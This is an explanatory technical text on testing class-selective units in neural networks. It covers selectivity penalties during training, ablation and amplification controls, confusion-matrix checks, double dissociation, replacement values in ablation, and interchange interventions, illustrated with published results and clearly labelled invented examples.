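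Li measured the whole output of each network and made no class predictions. A pair of matched features can pass the test and still affect two similar classes differently, because the test allows the changes they cause in the output to differ by up to half the size of the first. If only a small part of a feature's effect lies along the direction that separates cat from dog, its match could lack that part, or even reverse it, and still pass. Sharma's eight features came from one autoencoder with 8,192 features, so it is unknown whether a second autoencoder would contain a Boeing 747 feature with the same effect on the margin.

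## Changing training instead of the trained network

Ablation shows what one trained network loses when a unit is removed. As Leavitt and Morcos pointed out, it can't show whether networks need class-selective units to classify well, because the remaining weights were learned with that unit in place. Removing the dog units from one network may ruin its accuracy on dogs, but another network trained on the same pictures might recognise dogs just as well without any dog units.

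Training the same network again can lead to a different solution. In *Why Does It Look There?*, researchers trained a network twice on handwritten digits and tracked which visual patterns went with rising confidence in each digit. To separate 7s from 2s, the first network started with the corner at the right of the 7, and the second started with a dot at the top centre. The second network also mistook more 7s for 2s. An ablation result from one of these networks might not hold for the other, so a claim about networks in general needs experiments that change the training.

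### A penalty on selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log p_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class *c*. In the second term, $\mu_{SI}$ is the mean selectivity index, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units don't dominate. When α is negative, selective units raise the loss, so training makes units less selective, and a positive α has the opposite effect. The second term leaves out the output layer, whose units have to be selective because each one stands for a class.

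For these 2020 experiments, Leavitt and Morcos used three convolutional networks, two trained on CIFAR-10 and one on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They trained 20 copies for each value of α.

| Network and dataset | Selectivity without penalty | Selectivity with penalty | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | not significant |
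| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 |
| VGG16 variant, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG16 variant, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 |

Training to reduce class selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent, and ResNet20 kept its accuracy with selectivity cut by a factor of 2.5. Training to increase selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks even at the smallest setting, and ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent at stronger settings. It also left many ResNet20 units inactive on every image, but a ReLU variant that prevents this recovered little of the lost accuracy.

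The evidence against selectivity is weaker near the output. When Leavitt and Morcos applied the penalty only to the last three layers, ResNet18's accuracy rose by less than half a point and ResNet20's fell. Most experiments on class-selective units, including those of Chouman and colleagues, intervene in late layers.

Whether selectivity is harmful also depends on the test. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) found that networks with lower selectivity were more robust to naturalistic damage to the images but less robust to adversarial changes, which are designed to cause errors using knowledge of the network's weights.

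### What a low index can hide

A unit with a low index can still distinguish classes. If a unit has an index of 0.09 and the same average activation for each of the nine classes it doesn't prefer, it responds to those classes about 84 per cent as strongly as to its preferred class. Later layers can magnify this difference.

Adding a constant to a unit's activations also lowers the index. If we add 10 to every class average of the invented unit A, its index drops from 0.72 to 0.16, although the differences between classes stay the same and the next layer can subtract the constant. An added constant probably doesn't explain the main result, because Leavitt and Morcos repeated the measurement with a different score. They took the pictures that activated a unit most and computed the share that belonged to the most common class. The penalty lowered this share too, and adding a constant can't change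 it.

Alternatively, the penalty may only have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective combinations they could find. The penalty made even these less selective on average across the network, but it hardly changed their selectivity in the last two convolutional layers. Steering along a direction might therefore still work in a late layer of such a network, even where no single unit is selective enough to be worth amplifying.

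The index barely distinguishes a unit for one class from a unit shared equally by two similar classes, which still scores 0.8 when there are ten classes. The penalty therefore discourages both kinds of unit, and the accuracy figures can't show which kind is unnecessary. A unit that responds equally to all six CIFAR-10 animals and to no vehicle scores only 0.29, so the penalty adds much less to the loss for units that respond to a whole category.

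If training shifted towards such units, errors within categories should rise. Leavitt and Morcos report only overall accuracy, which could hide this rise. ResNet20 lost 2 percentage points of accuracy at very low selectivity, or about 200 test images. If all of these were cats and dogs mistaken for each other, accuracy on those two classes would have fallen by 10 points. A confusion matrix for each trained network would have shown whether errors within categories rose, without any further training.

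### Selective units in the first epochs

If networks can do without so much of their selectivity, it is odd that training produces it. To find out why, Ranadive and colleagues tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell within a few epochs in the first three of the network's four modules but stayed high in the last.

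They also ablated channels at different stages of training. In the first and third modules, removing the most selective channels reduced the network's accuracy by a larger share in the early epochs than later on. The pattern was less clear in the second module. Still, at every stage, removing random channels from these modules did more damage than removing the most selective ones.

Ranadive and colleagues then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three modules, at a strength of α = −20, and varied when they switched it on.

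| Epochs with the penalty | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| from the start onward | much lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| the first four only | lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |
| from epoch 5 onward | almost none |

Starting the penalty after one epoch was nearly as harmless as starting it after five. The second row of the table shows that a network that missed the early rise in selectivity caught up once the penalty was removed, so Ranadive and colleagues' conclusion that this rise is essential to successful training looks too strong. Lasting harm occurred only when the penalty covered both the first epoch and the rest of training. These modules may need selective units at some point, early or late, and be able to lose them afterwards. Adding selectivity in the early epochs did not help.

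One of their measurements comes close to measuring confusion between classes. They counted how often the network gave each answer and averaged the counts for the five most frequent. When the penalty was on from the start of training, the network overused a few classes in the early epochs, and the effect then faded. They don't name the classes, and the average would be the same whether the network mistook other breeds of dog for a few breeds or gave default answers unrelated to the pictures.

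### Assigning filters to classes during training

A different design lets similar classes share filters and records which classes share them. In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave every filter in the last convolutional layer a gate for each class, a number between 0 and 1. In some epochs (one in three on CIFAR-10), they multiplied each filter's activation by its gate for the picture's correct class. A filter whose gate for "cat" is 0 contributes nothing on pictures of cats in those epochs, so the network has to learn to compute the cat logit from other filters. Training also adjusts the gates and penalises their total, but each filter must keep a gate of 1 for at least one class. The gates are not used at test time because the correct class is unknown.

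Assigning filters to classes during training made ablation far more effective. When Liang and colleagues removed the filters assigned to airplanes from a CIFAR-10 network, it no longer recognised airplanes. An ordinary network still recognised them after losing the 10 per cent of filters most active on airplanes. So training partly determines whether a class depends on a small group of filters, and the redundancy that weakens the effect of ablation in ordinary networks is not inevitable.

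Gating had little effect on accuracy. The gated network scored 91.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 91.7 for ordinary training, and 67.8 against 69.8 on ImageNet. This seems at odds with the damage that Leavitt and Morcos saw from even slight pressure towards selectivity. The difference may be due to the gates acting on only one layer and in only some epochs.

Liang and colleagues published confusion matrices for the ablated networks, but they comment only on the classes whose filters they removed. They don't discuss whether the networks classified airplanes as ships. A second test also removed the filters for the sixth class (dog, in the dataset's usual order), but they don't discuss whether the networks then classified dogs as cats.

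They do examine ordinary errors, and found that on misclassified pictures the pattern of active filters overlapped strongly between car and truck and between ship and airplane. They suggest that filters shared by two classes cause these mistakes. However, a truck labeled "car" must have a high car logit, so the car filters should be active on it whatever the cause of the error. The gates of their CIFAR-10 network also added up to the lowest possible total, which means that practically every filter was assigned to a single class. The more likely explanation is that some trucks activated filters assigned to cars.

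The ImageNet network would be better for studying how classes share filters. It had 512 filters for 1,000 classes, and the gate total works out to about 1.6 classes per filter. Liang and colleagues could have checked whether classes that share a filter look alike, and whether removing that filter makes the network confuse them more or less.

### Leaving out cats and dogs with a black and orange edge

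The cat–dog experiment in *Why Does It Look There?* changed the training images but not the loss. The researchers divided images into patches and sorted the patches into 128 groups by the network's activations. They then tracked how the network's attention to each group changed along with its confidence in each class. The group most associated with cat–dog confusion showed a black and orange edge.

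To test whether this pattern caused the confusion, they fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 (trained it a little further) on a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained one version on all of these pictures twice. They trained the other first without the cat and dog pictures with the edge, then on all of the pictures. The table gives means and standard deviations over five repeats.

| Fine-tuning | Cats and dogs mistaken for each other | Overall accuracy |
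|---|---|---|
| all pictures twice | 261.2 ± 30.8 | 81.43% ± 2.79 |
| without the edge pictures, then all | 238.6 ± 21.9 | 84.02% ± 2.70 |

The rows compare two ways of fine-tuning rather than results before and after it. The researchers give no figures for the CIFAR-10 network before fine-tuning. The difference of about 23 pictures is only 1.3 times its standard error, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in five repeats.

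Removing an equal number of other pictures might have worked just as well. The researchers didn't test this, and they don't say how many pictures they removed. The error totals give some reason to doubt that the black and orange edge was the main cause of the improvement. On the standard test set of 10,000 pictures, the two accuracies correspond to about 1,857 and 1,598 errors, a fall of 14 per cent. Confusions between cats and dogs fell by only 9 per cent. If the edge had been the main cause, one would expect them to have fallen by more than errors overall.

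Leaving out cats and dogs also makes both classes rarer in the first pass. A rarer class tends to receive fewer predictions, as with the trucks in the textbook network. The network might therefore have labelled some cats "deer" instead of "dog", which would lower the number of cat–dog confusions without making it better at recognising cats. Removing the same number of randomly chosen cats and dogs would control for both this effect and the shorter first pass.

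In a similar test on handwritten 4s and 9s, with another network, the effect looks more specific. Confusions between the two digits fell from 12.6 to 10.8 while overall accuracy stayed at 99.1 per cent, though the drop is less than two images.

Of these training experiments, the one on cats and dogs is the most relevant to confusion between similar classes, because it targets a feature they share and measures the errors between them. But it doesn't identify the units that respond to the edge. Ablating those units in both fine-tuned networks, and counting cat–dog errors on test pictures with and without the edge, would test whether the edge affects those errors through these units.

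## Controls that separate class-specific effects from shared ones

Researchers who remove class-selective units usually remove an equal number of random units for comparison, which is a matched-budget control. A set of units can pass this test without being specific to its class, as shown by the invented results below, given in percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Units removed | Dog | Cat | Truck |
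|---|---|---|---|
| eight "dog" units | 40 | 35 | 3 |
| eight random units | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Intervening on the "dog" units lowers accuracy on dogs by 40 points, compared with 3 for random units, so the "dog" units do matter more. But accuracy on cats falls almost as much, which shows that the units help classify both animals. Testing only on dogs would make them look specific to dogs.

Comparing dogs with cats takes more pictures than comparing chosen units with random ones, because the gap is smaller. Suppose the test uses 100 pictures of each class, all classified correctly before the intervention. The difference between the losses for dogs and cats has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap of 5 could easily be chance. With all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures per class, the standard error falls to about 2 points. The gap of 37 points between chosen and random units is clear at either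 sample size.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Chouman and colleagues, running all ten sets of filters on the full test set would take 100,000 classifications. That is little computation for such a small network, and it would give the loss for every combination of filter set and class. Reporting margins, as Sharma does, is also useful because the same disturbance reduces accuracy more in a class that the network recognises by only a small margin.

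### Units selective for a similar class

Removing eight cat units is a stricter control for removing eight dog units than removing eight random units. Many random units are inactive on pictures of dogs, so removing them changes nothing, whereas cat units are often active on dogs. If accuracy on dogs falls as much without the cat units as without the dog units, the dog units have no special role in recognising dogs. If it falls much less without the cat units, the researcher can rule out that removing any set of animal-selective units would have lowered it as much.

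The two sets must not overlap, which the primary-class rule guarantees.

Chouman and colleagues' amplification experiment includes a comparison that partly separates class-specific effects from shared ones. Amplifying filters chosen by the primary-class rule produced the target class in 76.3 per cent of trials, while amplifying random filters did so in 6.7 per cent. Filters ranked by their selectivity for the target, including those that may respond more to another class, succeeded in 58.9 per cent. So three-quarters of the advantage over random filters did not depend on the target being the filter's main class.

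### Double dissociation

Even a comparison with cat units can mislead if one set of units is more influential or one class is easier to disturb. The next table gives invented losses for two networks.

| Units removed | Network 1: dog | Network 1: cat | Network 2: dog | Network 2: cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" units | 40 | 20 | 40 | 8 |
| "cat" units | 16 | 8 | 7 | 35 |

In network 1, removing either the dog units or the cat units harms dog classification twice as much as cat classification, and removing the dog units harms both classes two and a half times as much as removing the cat units does. These two general differences account for all four measurements. They explain why removing the dog units harms dog classification more than cat classification, and more than removing the cat units does, so neither comparison is evidence of a class-specific effect.

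Network 2 shows a double dissociation, meaning that intervening on each set of units harms that set's own class more than the other class. Neither a fragile class nor an influential set of units can produce this pattern alone.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for domains of tasks in a language model. For every domain, removing the domain's own neurons lowered accuracy on its tasks more than removing neurons from outside it did, and tasks outside the domain were hurt more by the removal of outside neurons. However, separating a domain from everything outside it is easier than separating cats from dogs, because a domain has less in common with the tasks outside it than cats have with dogs.

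A double dissociation covers only the two classes tested. Units that separate dogs from cats may also help the model recognize horses. CIFAR-10 has 21 pairs of classes within the same category (animals or vehicles), and a full table of ten sets of units by ten classes covers them all.

### The full change in the confusion matrix

Subtracting the confusion matrix before the ablation from the one after it shows which answers the network gives instead. The invented matrix below gives the change per 100 pictures, and its losses match those for the dog units in the first table.

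| True class | Predicted dog | Predicted cat | Predicted deer | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | −40 | +4 | +35 | +1 |
| cat | −1 | −35 | +35 | +1 |
| truck | 0 | 0 | +3 | −3 |

The dog and cat rows show the same shift toward "deer", probably because the units carry evidence shared by cats and dogs and the network answers "deer" when this evidence is missing. The dog row alone would have suggested that the units help the network tell dogs in particular from deer. The network relabeled hardly any dogs as cats, so the units contribute little to separating those two classes.

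The matrix should cover all test pictures, including those that the network misclassified beforehand, so that it also shows gains.

### A default class under strong perturbation

Amplification needs a similar check. Suppose that strongly amplifying any group of units makes a network classify every picture as "frog". The frog units would then appear to work perfectly, even though amplifying other units would have the same effect.

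A low average success rate for random units does not rule out a default class. Frog is the target in 9 of the 90 source–target pairs, so if intervening on random units always produced "frog", it would succeed in 10 per cent of pairs. The 6.7 per cent that Chouman and colleagues found for random filters is therefore compatible with a strong default, and deer would be the obvious candidate in their network.

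The remedy is to calculate the advantage over random units separately for each target *t*:

$$\text{advantage}_t = P(t \mid \text{amplify units for } t) - P(t \mid \text{amplify random units})$$

Here *P* is the share of pictures of other classes that the network assigns to *t*. Both terms use the same number of units and the same factor. If frog is the network's default class, its advantage is close to zero. Counting how often the frog units lead the network to choose each of the other classes would also reveal spillover to similar animals.

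### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, measured how much the replacement value in an ablation matters. They compared four values: zero, the neuron's mean, its most common value (the "peak"), and its value on a random input. They removed random neurons from the attention layers, which pass information between patches or words, in a vision transformer and three language models. The table gives the percentage accuracy with half of the attention-layer neurons removed, for the vision transformer on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and for the language model Mistral 7B on predicting the next word or word fragment.

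| Replacement | Vision transformer | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| no neurons removed | 80.32 | 60.05 |
| zero | 48.65 | 48.03 |
| mean | 48.65 | 49.71 |
| peak | 47.72 | 51.30 |
| value on a random input | 39.29 | 17.93 to 27.01 |

In the vision transformer, the first three methods gave practically the same result. This is unsurprising, because most attention neurons have activations spread evenly around zero, so their mean and most common value are close to zero. A ReLU unit's mean activation can be well above zero, so the choice of method matters more in the convolutional networks that most ablation studies of class-selective units use.

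Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that ablation does harm by removing the information a neuron carries, and that it can also do harm by pushing later layers into states that rarely occur. The second effect probably explains why resampling did the most damage. For the vision transformer, the inserted activations came from an image of random pixels, which is unlike any photograph. Resampling from real pictures might give a different result.

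Their neurons were random, so the experiment doesn't show whether the choice of replacement changes a comparison between classes. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* gives some evidence on this, because it repeated its comparison with zeros, with means, and with each neuron's activation on an alternative input that calls for a different answer. The alternative input caused the largest drop, as expected, because it supplies evidence for a wrong answer rather than only removing evidence for the right one. But neurons from the domain being tested mattered more under all three methods.

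The finding that ablating one set of units lowers accuracy more than ablating another may therefore be more reliable than the measured size of either drop. A researcher who reports that ablating eight units lowers accuracy on dogs by 40 points should state what value replaced the units' activations, and ideally repeat the test with another value.

### Activations outside the normal range

Chouman and colleagues multiplied activations by 30, 50 and 70 in their main test, and by up to 1,000 when they tuned individual pairs. Suppose a filter's activation averages 1 on ordinary pictures and never exceeds 6. Multiplying an activation of 1 by 30 gives five times that maximum. With a factor of 30, the result stays within the normal range only if the original activation was at most 0.2. With a factor of 1,000, the limit is 0.006.

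Later layers have never processed such values, so their response is weak evidence of how the network handles ordinary pictures. A flip to the target at a very large factor still shows that the amplified units' connections to the output favour the target over all nine other classes, because these units then outweigh all the others, as in the worked model. Most sets of random units lack this property. But the flip does not show whether the same units affect the prediction at their normal strength, when other filters also contribute.

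A more informative measure compares the smallest change that flips the prediction with the units' activations on real pictures of the target class. If setting cat units to their level on an average cat picture changes a prediction from dog to cat, those units could plausibly determine predictions on ordinary pictures. If the change requires 50 times that level, the units can still be used to control the output, but they probably don't determine ordinary predictions by themselves.

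### Settings tuned after a failure

An intervention tested at one fixed factor has one chance to work. If a researcher responds to a failure by trying other factors, other pictures or more units, the chance of at least one success rises with every attempt. At a success rate of 6.7 per cent, random filters would succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts for about 75 per cent of pairs. Attempts on the same pair are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a fair control still has to give random filters the same number of attempts.

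If a researcher tunes an intervention's settings until it succeeds, the result supports only the claim that some setting works for that pair of classes. To estimate how reliably the method works, the researcher can choose the settings on one set of images and measure success on another.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn about choices of this kind in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. Psychologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom, and they include which observations to exclude, which measures to combine and when to stop collecting data. Each choice may seem reasonable, but making it after seeing the results favours the answer the researcher hoped for.

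One partial remedy is to report which comparisons are post hoc and correct for the number of comparisons. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compared ways of choosing features in language models. In 24 of 28 cases, removing features chosen by their estimated effect on the output changed the output more than removing features chosen by the difference between class averages. The paper labels this comparison post hoc. The average advantage was significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but not after correction for five such comparisons. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so a study that tests 90 pairs separately would need a threshold of about 0.06 per cent. Without a correction, it would produce four or five false positives on average if the intervention never worked.

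### Ninety pairs from ten classes

The 90 source–target pairs are not independent tests. Nine pairs use the same eight filters for "deer", so if those filters happen to work well, all nine are likely to succeed. Each source class also appears in nine pairs. Chouman and colleagues count 270 trials by testing every pair at three factors, but a pair that flips at 30 will often flip at 50 and 70 too. All the trials also use the same trained network.

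If the 270 trials were independent, the 76.3 per cent success rate would have a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. If all 27 trials for each target succeeded or failed together, there would be only ten independent results and the standard error would be about 13 points. The true standard error is somewhere between these values. The difference of nearly 70 points from random filters is convincing even with the larger error. The 17-point gain from the primary-class rule is less certain, and so are comparisons between categories, since only four of the classes are vehicles.

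One way to allow for this dependence is to resample whole groups of related results. Wang and Lu (2026) do this in *Inference Dynamics* when studying how classifiers use backgrounds and other visual cues. Some of their pictures contribute two results, one for the background and one for an object beside the car to be classified. When they estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing pictures at random, they keep both results from a picture together. The equivalent here would be to draw classes instead of pairs, although ten classes are too few for a precise estimate. Training several networks on a dataset with more classes would help more.

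### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention replaces activations with those from another real input. To test cat units, a researcher runs the network on a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat, copies the cat units' activations from the cat run into the dog run, and runs the remaining layers. Unlike multiplication, this method can activate units that are silent on the dog picture.

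In the invented network with fur, snout and wheel units, the activations are 2, 1 and 0 on a picture of a dog and 0, 0 and 2 on a picture of a truck. Copying the truck's wheel activation into the dog's run raises the truck logit from −1.0 to 1.4, but the network still predicts dog, whose logit is 2.2. Copying the fur activation too lowers the dog logit to 0.2 and raises the truck logit to 2.4, so the prediction changes to truck. Giving the wheel unit alone its activation from the truck picture therefore doesn't change the prediction, although adding 3 to its activation did.

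Interchange can also reverse a difference between classes, which ablation with a constant can't do. Suppose the snout unit has an average activation of 1 on dogs and 0.4 on cats. Its weight for dog exceeds its weight for cat by 0.5, so it adds 0.5 to dog's lead over cat on an average dog and 0.2 on an average cat. Setting the unit to zero, its mean or any other constant makes these contributions equal. Exchanging activations between dogs and cats makes the contribution larger on cats than on dogs. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* derives the general rule that, when a later layer reads the unit linearly, a constant can weaken the difference between classes or shift all classes together, but can't reverse the difference.

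Ablating a component and replacing its output can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters. Suppose dog leads cat by 1.0 on a picture of a dog, and two components each contribute 0.5 of that lead. On a picture of a cat, each component instead favors cat by 0.7. Zeroing one component on the dog picture leaves dog ahead by 0.5, but replacing its output with the value from the cat picture shifts the lead by 1.2, so cat wins. An experimenter who used only ablation would conclude that both components are dispensable. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that there are cases where every single replacement flips the decision and no single ablation does.

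*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found a gap between the effects of inserting activations and of ablation in a pretrained language model. In five examples, the effects differed by 0.224 to 0.852, on a scale where 1 means that insertion fully restores the original behaviour. Five examples from one circuit are too few to estimate how large the gap usually is. The researchers had also found the circuit using insertion, which may have favoured that method.

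Wang and Lu applied a matched form of replacement to image classifiers. Instead of a picture of another class, they used the same object with one cue changed, such as the same bird on land instead of water. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's positions with those from the second picture. They then calculated how much of the cue's effect this removed:

$$W = \frac{z(\text{original}) - z(\text{after replacement})}{z(\text{original}) - z(\text{second picture})}$$

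where *z* is the logit of the class predicted for the original picture. *W* is 1 if the replacement has the same effect as changing the cue in the picture, and 0 if it has no effect. They prefer this to zeroing or adding noise because both can create states that no plausible picture would produce.

Wang and Lu replaced all channels at some positions. This worked in early layers but usually stopped working about 60 per cent of the way through the network, by which point the cue's influence had spread to other positions. A failed replacement late in a network is so only weak evidence that the network does not use the cue. The same caution probably applies to class-selective units, although experiments on those units differ in that they replace only some channels, and do so at every position.

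Their controls would transfer well to dog units. One used a second picture with a different background of the same kind, such as another stretch of water. Another replaced activations at random positions covering the same area. Neither reproduced the pattern they found for the cue. An equivalent control for dog units is to insert activations from a different dog, which should leave the prediction unchanged. If the prediction often changes, part of the effect comes from the disturbance caused by inserting activations.

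Interchange also has weaknesses. Each inserted value is realistic, but the combination may not be, since eight cat-like activations among many dog-like ones could be as unusual as an inserted zero. The cat and dog pictures also differ in pose and background, and the head may be in a different place. Using many cats for each dog would average out some of these differences. When Wang and Lu chose their replacement backgrounds in two ways, the depth at which replacement stopped working differed by a median of 11 per cent of the network's depth, so the choice of second picture affects the results.

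### The case for simpler tests

Amplification and ablation with random controls take little compute and need no matched pictures. Together they also rule out mere correlation, as Chouman and colleagues argue. A filter that responds to dogs without influencing the output would fail both tests, so if the chosen filters pass, the network's output depends on them.

The simpler tests are enough to check whether a search tool finds filters that affect an answer, since those filters need not be exclusive to one class. They are also a sensible first step, because units that do no better than random ones need no further checks. But showing that filters affect the answer "dog" does not show that they are "the dog filters". That second claim implies that the filters are specific to dogs, so testing it requires measurements on other classes, such as cats, which neither test includes.

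Leavitt and Morcos argue that a hypothesis should predict a specific result and name an alternative that predicts a different one. They start with the claim that selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function, which no result could refute, and make it more specific in steps. The final version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. The alternative is that networks rely more on combinations of neurons, which predicts a larger drop from removing such a combination.

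Claims about features, rather than classes, suit shared units well. If a unit detects fur, equal losses on cats and dogs support the claim about fur and refute only the label "dog unit". A testable claim about dog units could be that removing them lowers accuracy on dogs by at least 20 percentage points more than on any other animal. If the units instead serve several animals, removing them should cause similar losses on those animals. Losses of 40 points on dogs and 35 on cats would refute the first claim, even if removing random units caused little loss.
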